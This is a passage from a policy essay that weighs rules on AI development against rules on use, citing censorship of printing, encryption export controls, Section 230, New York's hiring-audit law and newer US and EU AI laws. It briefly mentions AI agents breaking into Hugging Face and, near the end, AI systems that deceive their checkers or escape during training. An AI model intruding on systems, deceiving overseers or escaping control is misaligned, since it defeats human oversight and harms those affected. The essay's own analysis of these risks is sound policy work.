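Historians have also offered explanations that do not depend on a ban, including opposition from scribes, weak demand and the difficulty of printing Arabic letters, which Titleman lists in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*. Cheap handwritten pamphlets already circulated widely in the seventeenth century, according to *The Order and Disorder of Communication*. Jews had a press in Istanbul from 1493 and Armenians from the 1560s, both using their own alphabets, so the printing press was neither unknown nor illegal in itself.

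Printing after the 1720s gives some support to the idea that demand was weak. Müteferrika and his successors published only 33 books by the end of the century, fewer than one would expect if a ban had been holding back eager readers. However, the permission to print was exclusive and excluded religious subjects, which would have sold best. The Ottoman case is too uncertain to count as a production control that worked for nearly three centuries, or as one that failed.

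### What the cases support

Controls on printing failed at some aims and succeeded at others. In England they kept the lawful trade small for decades but did not keep seditious books out of circulation, as the judges of 1637 admitted of the earlier decree. The Index reduced the printing of forbidden authors. Because it was a list of forbidden works, it is evidence that some rules on use can work when a local government enforces them, but it offers little support for limiting the number of AI developers.

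Rival jurisdictions did more than the printing press itself to defeat censorship. Parliament could not control printers in Oxford, and the theologians of Paris had less power over printers in Lyon, and even less over those in Holland. Book importers had to bring heavy bales past customs officers, whereas a user in London can download an AI model published in China. Controls on the release of models therefore probably need more agreement between governments than controls on books did.

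The third step of the argument also overstates the change. England shifted most of its effort from licensing printing to punishing unlawful publications, but it still used taxes, copyright and, later, a register of presses. Similarly, a government that stopped licensing AI developers could still ask chip sellers to record their customers.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The comparison with printing works best for models that already exist. Ordinary craftsmen made presses from wood and iron, which is why the rule-makers of 1637 had to worry about carpenters and smiths. A downloaded model is even easier to reproduce, since nobody has to build anything. But training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, and no seventeenth-century printer needed anything comparable. A government is more likely to find such a project than L'Estrange was to find a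 press in a cellar, at least until the cost of training an equally capable model falls.

Books also have their effects through their readers. A pamphlet calling for rebellion does nothing until someone reads it, agrees and acts, and a court can then punish the author, the rebel or both. Locke's rule that a man should answer for print as he does for speech suits an AI model that writes pamphlets, but it is harder to apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which did not have to persuade anyone. Computer code can be both speech and a working tool, a problem that courts faced in the 1990s when the American government tried to control encryption software.

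The case for punishment after publication also depends on the harm leaving someone able to punish and something to repair. Defoe's readers could reply to him, but a government cannot reverse an epidemic by convicting the person who started it. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for biological weapons than it ever was for libel.

Censors also feared irreparable harm from heresy. They believed that a bad book could cost its readers eternal life, and Charles II thought that unlicensed printing had helped bring about a civil war. People have used this fear to justify a great deal of censorship that almost nobody now defends. Those who raise it about AI can test whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen before they decide who may have the model, whereas the censors had no comparable test for books.

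## What the history of the internet shows

The internet is a more recent precedent than printing, and many people regard it as a success for light regulation. Perault relies on it when he says that governments have long regulated how people use technology, not how companies make it. Spelled out, his analogy goes roughly like this:

1. American law put no duties on the people who designed the internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. The main ones are TCP/IP for networking, HTTP for websites and SMTP for email.
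2. Anyone who broke the law using them had to answer for it, whether a developer, a company or a user.
3. A boom in new products followed.
4. An AI model is like a protocol, and the products built on it are like websites.
5. Legislators should therefore leave models alone and act on what people do with them.

The first step is largely true, although the government also helped the internet develop. The Defense Department funded the development of TCP/IP. Perault credits a 1992 law with helping the boom, and that law let a publicly funded network carry more commercial traffic.

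### Why the network ignores content

Engineers had their own reasons for keeping the protocols simple. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) set out what became known as the end-to-end principle. If a function can be performed completely and correctly only with information that the programs at the two ends of a connection have, the designer should put it in those programs and not in the network.

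Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network may lose or alter data, the first computer's disk may misread the file, a program may contain a bug, or either machine may crash. Even a perfect network prevents only the first kind of error. A careful program therefore has to check the whole file after it arrives, by calculating a short number from its contents and comparing it with the number calculated in the same way from the original. Once the program does this, extra reliability inside the network only saves some repeat transmissions.

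Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed that files would arrive intact because their network checked data on each leg of its journey. But one relay computer had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million, at a point where no check applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

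Saltzer and colleagues also applied the principle to encryption. If the network encrypts the messages, users have to trust it with the keys, and the data is exposed once it reaches the other end. Having the programs at each end encrypt the messages instead keeps the contents hidden from the network.

A network built this way may still be able to police its users, though imperfectly. Whether a message is part of a fraud depends on what the sender and recipient intend, which a machine that forwards packets of data cannot detect. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from context. But the 1984 paper, which is about engineering, allows for imperfect functions inside a network when they are useful. If a network loses one message in 100, for example, a file of 500 messages will arrive complete on the first attempt less than 1% of the time, so some checking along the way is worthwhile.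 An imperfect filter may also be good enough for a censor.

The principle fits downloadable AI models better than hosted ones. The maker of a downloaded model sees no more of its use than a protocol's designer does, but a company that hosts a model is, in the 1984 paper's terms, at one end of the connection.

### Export limits on encryption

The US government's main attempt to control an internet technology near its source concerned encryption. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, who oppose government access to private messages, recount it in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015). Governments were almost the only users of strong encryption until 1976, when the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate in secret. In their method, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a private key that unscrambles it.

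American intelligence agencies feared losing their ability to read foreign communications. Until 1996 the government classed encryption products as munitions and usually refused export licences for those with keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for some uses, such as banking. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long a computer testing a billion keys a second would need to try every possible key.

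| Key length | Treatment under the export rules | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Usual limit in the mid-1990s | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | No licence needed under the policy of 1998 | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | Standard for online commerce by 1999, freely exportable for most buyers from 2000 | About 10²² years |

The 40-bit limit became more burdensome without anyone changing it, because faster computers made a 40-bit key less secure each year. Compute thresholds for AI, by contrast, become looser over time.

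Americans could lawfully make, sell and use any encryption they liked at home. The export rules still affected them, because many companies could not afford to produce both a strong version for Americans and a weak one for export, so they sold the weak one to everybody. Putting a program on the internet also counted as exporting it. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a program that encrypts email and files. Foreigners obtained copies, although it was posted only on American sites. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him.

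The line between an idea and a tool was hard to draw. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography textbook. Officials allowed the book but restricted a floppy disk containing the same source code printed in the book.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed giving Americans strong encryption that the police could still decode. Telephone makers would install a government-designed microchip called Clipper. Each chip would have its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decode a call. The scheme was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many of the phones that the chip would become the standard.

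Only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favorable, and a poll found that 80% of Americans opposed it. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to when so many others were on sale.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking investigators' access. Each encrypted call carried a block of data that investigators could use to find the key, but a user could get around that block by trying many combinations. The government then proposed that private companies hold the keys, and offered looser export rules to firms that took part. Few outside the administration wanted this either. A group of leading cryptographers warned that storing so many keys would be complex and insecure, and the European Commission rejected the idea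 in 1997.

### How the export controls ended

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the restrictions were reversed mostly by executive action and partly by court rulings.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, the academic paper describing it, and instructions in English. He sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim to control the paper. A district judge held that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the rules were an unconstitutional licensing scheme. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, set no deadline for the president to decide applications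 referred to him, and did not allow applicants to challenge the final decision in court. Critics made similar complaints about the order against Anthropic in June 2026.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeal court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they did. Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining rules and lost in 2003 because the judge found that he had no standing to sue. Karn's case had failed in 1996. The litigation probably added to the pressure on the government, but no final judgment in either man's case forced it to loosen the rules.

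Commercial and political pressure mattered more. A study published in June 1999 found more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and the products were about as good as American ones. An industry-minded institute had projected American losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, sponsored a bill to relax the limits. The White House announced in September 1999 that it would remove nearly all restrictions on retail products, and the new rules followed in January.

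Whether the controls failed depends on what they were for. They could not keep strong encryption from capable criminals, who could use PGP from 1991. But Kehl and colleagues accept that the controls let the government delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, and ordinary foreign customers of Apple and Microsoft often received weak encryption or none. That may have been useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to read a great deal of foreign traffic, but it was close to useless to a police force worried about terrorists. Controls on large American AI companies could likewise restrict ordinary customers but not capable criminals, who could use Chinese open-weight models instead.

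### Weaknesses that outlasted the rules

To comply with the export limits, engineers built a weak "export-grade" mode into the software that protects web traffic. Many left it there after the limits ended. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which forced vulnerable browsers to use keys that an attacker could break in hours.

That May, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues disclosed a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). When a browser connects to a website, the two first exchange messages to agree on a method of encryption. An attacker between them could alter these messages so that the site supplied a 512-bit export-grade key and the browser accepted it as an ordinary one. (These keys rest on a different mathematical problem from the 40-bit keys above, so they have to be much longer.) Because many sites used the same prime number in the calculation,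 an attacker could do most of the work in advance. After about a week of computing for one prime, the researchers could break a connection that used it in around a minute.

Logjam initially left 8.4% of the million most popular web domains vulnerable, along with all modern browsers. These figures measure exposure, not actual attacks. Kehl and colleagues blame the export policy directly, but engineers had 15 years to remove the weak mode, and Adrian and colleagues trace Logjam to a flaw in the protocol. Still, nobody would have needed the weak mode without the export rules. A control that makes companies ship less secure products can harm the government's own citizens long after officials have abandoned it.

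### The bomb-instructions law

Legislators also tried to control dangerous information. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law against such instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution* quotes her as distinguishing free speech from "teaching someone how to kill". It also reports that Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor and former prosecutor, thought a ban would be futile. He said terrorists would go to a library, and held up an Agriculture Department manual on explosives to show what they could find there.

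Narayanan and Kapoor say that Feinstein's first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information online. The version the Senate passed in June 1995 applied only if the person intended or knew that someone would use the information for a crime. House and Senate negotiators then removed the offence and asked the Justice Department for a study instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

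The US Justice Department reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed bomb-making instructions in reference books, underground publications and on the internet. It had circumstantial evidence that criminals had used them. It also found that existing law did not cover some troubling cases, but warned that the First Amendment would rule out an indiscriminate ban. In 1999, Congress made it a crime to teach bomb-making with the intent that someone use the lesson for a federal crime of violence, or to teach it to a particular person while knowing that they plan such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

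The final law is a use rule that places the duty on people who have the relevant context. Someone who publishes instructions to the world with no crime in mind does not break it. This history gives Perault a good precedent for targeting conduct, but only partly supports his view that existing law is usually enough, because Congress took four years to fill a gap that the Justice Department agreed existed. The law also left the instructions in circulation, a risk that a country can accept more easily with pipe bombs than with engineered viruses.

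### Who answered for harmful uses

The second step of the analogy, that people and companies had to answer for what they did online, conflicts with a law that Congress passed in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The person who wrote a defamatory post remains liable, but the site that hosts it usually is not.

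In 1997 a federal appeals court read the law broadly in a case that also grew out of the Oklahoma City bombing. An anonymous America Online user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the bombing with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and Zeran received a flood of abusive calls. The court held that America Online was immune even though Zeran had told it about the posts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Test of Time*, 2016). The judges reasoned that Congress wanted services to moderate their users' posts without becoming liable as publishers. Zeran never learned who had posted the advertisements, so the ruling left him with no one he could successfully sue.

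Courts have since used Section 230 to dismiss claims of negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024). The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims or certain sex-trafficking claims, and it does not protect a service from liability for content it helped to create. An AI company may therefore struggle to use it as a defense over text that its own model generates.

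The light regulation credited with the internet boom included Section 230, which shielded the application companies that Perault says the law should act on. His proposal would in that respect be stricter than the policy he cites as precedent. Someone who credits Section 230 with the boom could argue for shielding AI deployers too, but then a victim would again have to find an anonymous user.

### Control through intermediaries

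Many people in the 1990s expected the internet to escape national law. In the 2000s the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain showed why it had not, as did his fellow legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu in a joint book. A government can rarely reach every user or a foreign website, but it can give orders to companies with staff or assets in its territory, such as internet providers, search engines and payment firms. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their network addresses, and more by asking them. The judge accepted this imperfect control, and Yahoo soon banned most such items everywhere.

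China has gone furthest. It has filtered foreign websites since around the turn of the century, and it makes domestic companies censor their own users. Encryption prevents the filters from reading a web page but generally does not hide which site a person is visiting. After Wikipedia began encrypting all its pages in 2015, Chinese censors could no longer block single articles, and by 2019 they had blocked every language edition. Determined users can get around the filters with special software, but most people don't take the trouble, so the system has done much of what the government wanted for more than two decades.

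Intermediaries can also make serious mistakes when they lack context. A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block child pornography. Because many unrelated sites shared the same network address, providers blocked more than a million innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. A federal court struck the law down in 2004. Cloud providers could act as intermediaries for AI, but they would face the same difficulty if they had to judge from outside what their customers were doing.

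### Whether the law left manufacture alone

Perault overgeneralizes, even for the period he chose, when he says that governments regulate how people use technology and not how companies make it. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the police can tap them. The act leaves users free to encrypt their own calls, and it requires a company to decrypt a call only if the company supplied the encryption and holds the key.

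Copyright law went further and banned some tools outright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to make or sell products designed mainly to break the digital locks on films, music and software. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had published DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed with the *Bernstein* court that code is speech, but held that Congress could restrict what the program did. Copies of DeCSS remained easy to find. The ban worked better against established companies, which could not openly sell DVD-copying products.

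Governments have long regulated how manufacturers make cars and chemicals. Even ordinary computers must meet federal limits on radio interference before they go on sale.

A narrower version of Perault's claim is correct. American law has generally let makers of general-purpose computing tools design them without approval for each possible use. The copyright ban fits this pattern because it covers tools with one main purpose, not the computers that run them. The 2023 white paper on frontier AI proposed the opposite, with new duties for general-purpose models and none for narrow ones.

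### What was possible and what was wise

People cite the internet as evidence that governments cannot control a technology that spreads as software, and also as evidence that they do better not to try. Evidence for one of these claims often has little bearing on the other. China's filters show that a government can control much of what its people see online, but that doesn't mean a democracy should do the same. The United States never tried to license the design of protocols, so no one knows whether it could have.

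The record suggests that controls are more feasible when their aims are modest. Governments could influence most users through a few large companies, but they could not keep a copied program from someone who badly wanted it. This applies most directly to AI models that anyone can download. Encryption, like printing, is a weaker guide to governing the training of the largest models, because Bernstein and Zimmermann needed only ordinary computers.

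The evidence on desirability is weaker than the size of the boom suggests. Kehl and colleagues credit strong encryption with helping to start the internet economy, and name Amazon, eBay and PayPal among the companies founded within five years of Clipper's defeat. But all three began while the export limits were still in force, and Bernstein himself points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999. The boom began before the limits were lifted, so lifting them cannot have started it. However, Americans had strong encryption in the United States throughout, and online shops might have found it harder to win customers' trust if Clipper had become compulsory. Public research money, cheap computers and Section 230 may also have helped, and a single country's history cannot separate their effects.

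Dean Ball co-authored the proposal for regulating companies by their research spending and helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Mythos in 2026, he agrees that the United States succeeded with computers, software and the internet because it regulated them lightly, and he thinks a light touch should remain the starting point. But he argues that "AI really is different" and that doing nothing is unlikely to work.

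He still opposes a licensing agency, because he doubts that one body could cover every risk of a general-purpose technology or resist political pressure. He would instead have developers disclose what they know about the most serious risks, pay for specialised government testing, and let private auditors check the companies' safety claims. These measures would have made little sense for protocols such as TCP and HTTP. Their specifications were public, and they could not find software flaws or plan attacks, however many computers ran them.

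## What rules on use can and cannot do

Ball's proposed disclosures and audits would all apply to developers. A government that would rather not regulate developers can enforce existing law against people who do harm with AI, set extra duties for risky uses, or better protect the likely victims.

### Enforcing existing law

Laws against fraud, discrimination and carelessness rarely mention a tool, so most of them cover AI without amendment. For example, HIPAA, an American health privacy law, predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patient data, according to an essay in Tech Policy Press. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews applies to people who use AI to write them, not to the companies that make the models. Perault adds that rules on development don't protect consumers directly, because however complicated they are for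 engineers, they don't change whether a fraudster is liable.

Hiring is a harder example. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's lawsuit against the company iTutorGroup ended in a 2023 settlement, which does not bind other courts. *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on checking the claims of AI agents, therefore goes too far in crediting the suit with establishing that older discrimination laws cover AI hiring tools. The lawsuit was also an easy case, because the software automatically rejected all older applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law.

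A program that only slightly favours one group is much harder to catch. Rejected applicants cannot see how the software scored anyone else, and the commission usually needs a complaint before it can investigate. General law works best when the victim knows that something went wrong and can find out who did it.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Much of general law works through the threat of damages. By Shavell's four factors, that threat works best against people who understand the risk better than a regulator does, could pay for the harm and would probably be sued. Lawsuits also tend to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with cases where something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful people too.

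Suppose a small company wants an AI agent to run equipment at a chemical plant, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is

$1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

A safety device that costs $10,000 would remove the risk, so society should want the company to buy it. But the company has only $1 million in assets, and a court cannot make it pay more than that. Its expected liability is

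$1 million ÷ 1,000 = $1,000

On purely financial grounds, the company will not spend $10,000 to avoid an expected cost of $1,000. It would need more than $10 million in assets before the threat of a lawsuit made the device worth buying. If only one accident in five led to a successful suit, the company would need more than $50 million.

In general, let p be the chance of harm, h its size, w the user's wealth and s the chance that a victim sues successfully. Society gains from a precaution that removes the risk if it costs less than p × h, but the user gains only if it costs less than

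p × s × (h or w, whichever is smaller)

The gap between the two is widest for rare disasters caused by people who are poor or hard to identify. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, though not for terrorists, who will not buy it. If the law required the company to carry $1 billion of insurance, an insurer would either charge at least $1 million or insist on the safety device.

The state could also order companies to install the device, but it would have to know that the device exists and is worth the money, and regulators of a new technology often don't know this. Shavell therefore recommends, in a companion paper, using liability and regulation together.

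Liability is well suited to banks and hospitals that use AI because they are easy to find, have money and know their own business, although they may know little about the model. It is poorly suited to a fraudster who uses a cloned voice. Someone who uses a model to start an epidemic could not pay for a meaningful share of the harm, even if caught. Shavell thought existing law followed this pattern fairly well, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. AI can cause both kinds of harm, so liability for AI is too broad a policy to accept or reject as a whole.

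### Duties that grow with the risk

A legislature can also require precautions in advance for only the riskiest uses. In 2024, Howard called for rules on AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and no rules on developing models (quoted in Willison, 2024).

An article in Fortune (2026) argues for regulating activities instead of certifying models, because a certificate would have to cover every context in which a system might operate and every tool it might use, including tools not yet invented. The law regulates what drivers, doctors and power station operators do, and the article proposes treating AI similarly, with continuous checks on its performance. The comparison is a good argument for monitoring but not against testing beforehand, since doctors and drivers must pass exams before they can practise or drive alone.

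### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit in the past year, a summary of the results is public and the people concerned have been notified. The law does not require the tool to be fair, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

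The audits compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go through to the next stage. The impact ratio for women is then 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem, though not as proof of illegal discrimination.

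For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

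Employers have good reason to decide that it doesn't. A single continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas publishing poor results could lead to a discrimination suit that costs more. This may be one reason why nearly all the impact ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.8.

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap is very large, although not all such software falls under the law.

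The published results are also less reassuring because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.84, and another 50 applicants leave the question blank. If all 50 were women and 10 of them advanced, 52 of 150 women would have advanced in total, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change whether a tool's ratio fell below 0.8.

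Enforcement has been weak too. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

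The law also puts its duties on the party with less information. Most employers rent their software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see its training data or how it works. New York regulates employers in the city but has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

This is strong evidence against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them and then waiting for complaints from people who cannot tell whether it does. It does not show whether the law reduced or increased discrimination, and it does not cover a different approach, in which a city requires employers to register their tools and keeps the audits in one public place.

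### Laws that changed before they took effect

Other governments have written broader duties, but most of these do not yet apply to anyone. In March 2025, Texas legislators dropped HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments. Later that year, Texas passed a narrower law that mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as deploying an AI system to discriminate unlawfully.

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed it but asked the legislature to revisit it, and legislators deadlocked repeatedly over the changes. They passed a replacement in May 2026, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), they removed the requirements to take reasonable care against discrimination, maintain a risk management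 programme, carry out annual impact assessments, and report to the attorney general within 90 days.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. From 1 January 2027, a company must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. This requirement ends in 2030.

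These rights have an advantage over New York's published audits because they give information to the person harmed by the decision. An applicant who learns that the software had the wrong dates for her last job can use that to contest her rejection, which she can't do with an impact ratio for thousands of strangers.

Nobody yet knows when the attorney general can begin enforcing the law. The AI developer xAI sued over the 2024 version in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side. A court order that both sides requested bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers the replacement law. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to file its request.

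Businesses are still contesting those rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that Colorado has published no estimate of compliance costs. He asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general has instead offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw says this promise would not bind anyone later.

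The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Companies that supply or use AI for recruitment, credit scoring or policing would have had to comply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU said the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. A German lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

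Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time. She sees the main problem as the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems, and says the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes. The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early, because a system already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. A separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities.

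Simpler parts of the same Act kept to their timetable. Since February 2025 the EU has banned certain practices, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. The Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those makers since August 2026. A ban on a named practice doesn't need hundreds of pages of technical standards, and a regulator can supervise a small number of model makers without waiting for 27 countries to set up their own authorities.

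American states show a similar difference. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the developers of the most advanced models, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. Those laws passed partly because they require less than SB 1047 did. But broad rules on use also create opponents in every industry they cover, and the people they protect seldom know they have been harmed.

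### The burden on people who adopt AI

Supporters of governing use usually say it is better for innovation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governing use can be considerably worse for innovation, because it covers far more companies and far more of what they do. Ball had earlier endorsed the same view in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. If a rule on models costs each of ten developers $20 million a year, the total is $200 million. If a rule on use costs each of 100,000 businesses only $5,000 a year, the total is $500 million. Some businesses might also decide the software isn't worth the trouble, and society would lose any benefit from their using it.

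Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709. The bill defined a decision so broadly that the term might have covered every small step towards hiring someone, including asking a language model to help draft the job description. Companies would have had to answer technical questions about the software, which even AI researchers might struggle to do. To manage the legal risk, senior executives would probably have taken control of how their staff used AI. That would be a serious drawback if, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues, general-purpose technologies bring most of their economic benefit when many people experiment with them.

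By their own account, the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, which weakens their example of a small business advertising a job on social media. A larger employer could still have faced the problem.

Colorado's new law suggests that legislators can avoid the worst of this. It applies only if the software's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). It excludes advertising, most routine decisions, and general-purpose language models, provided that nobody has configured or marketed the models for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The law would probably not cover drafting a job description with a chatbot.

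A narrower law is easier to escape, however. California's rules on automated decisions, which also begin on 1 January 2027, apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a company falls outside them if someone understands the output, analyses it and has the authority to change the decision. That is a real safeguard if the person does the job properly, but a manager who approves 200 rankings in a morning looks much the same in the company's records as one who reads every application, so California may end up with New York's problem. Colorado's law covers tools that merely guide or assist a decision, and it has no exemption for small organisations or charities. It will therefore catch more companies that use a token reviewer to avoid the rules, but also burden more companies that have done nothing wrong.

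Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore strongest against paperwork that companies must complete before they use a tool for anything important. It is much weaker against fraud law, which places almost no burden on an honest company, or against a duty to explain a decision after somebody has lost a job or a loan.

### Making targets harder to hurt

Rules on users do little about people who ignore the law, but societies can also protect what those people might attack. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, meaning any change that reduces the expected harm from an AI capability without altering who has it. Such measures build the resilience that Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

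They divide adaptation according to where it interrupts the path to harm. In one example, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into giving him access to secret files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by keeping staff contact details private or punishing offenders reliably. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. If the manufacturer has planted false documents among the real ones, a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot be sure what to believe.

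These measures work whether the criminal used a closed model, an open-weight model or no model at all. They also avoid the argument from context, because nobody has to judge whether a request to write an email is honest.

Screening DNA orders would do something similar for biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the sequence each customer supplies with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check that anyone who orders a match works at a legitimate laboratory. An AI model might help a terrorist design a virus, but he would still need the DNA to make it.

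A buyer could evade screening by splitting an order between several companies, altering a sequence so that it no longer resembles the original, or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. A determined buyer will also look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so if 90% of suppliers screen their orders, the risk may fall by much less than 90%. Voluntary screening is therefore much weaker than a legal duty on every supplier, and a duty in one country is weaker than an international one. Such a duty would be a control on production, though of DNA rather than AI. Anyone who thinks that governments should never control production would have to object to it too.

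Fixing software flaws does not have the same weakness, because partial success still helps. A hospital that installs a fix is safer even if the hospital across town does not install it. But fixes can come slowly when volunteers have to write them, as Project Glasswing showed.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle for handling new dangers, in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, carried out the early part of this cycle when they funded work to protect infrastructure before tools that find software flaws became widespread. The cycle requires information that often only developers have, such as test results for an unreleased model. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want developers to report their plans and test results, and to release new models in stages so that others have time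 to prepare. A country that imposed no duties on developers would have to rely on them to do both voluntarily.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because each handover looks efficient. Their suggestions include limits on automation in high-stakes fields, human approval for certain decisions, and powers to remove a system that is doing harm. These measures could work while people can still tell a bad decision from a good one. But they offer little protection against a system that deceives the people who check it or escapes during training, before any institution has adopted it.

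### Who pays for resilience

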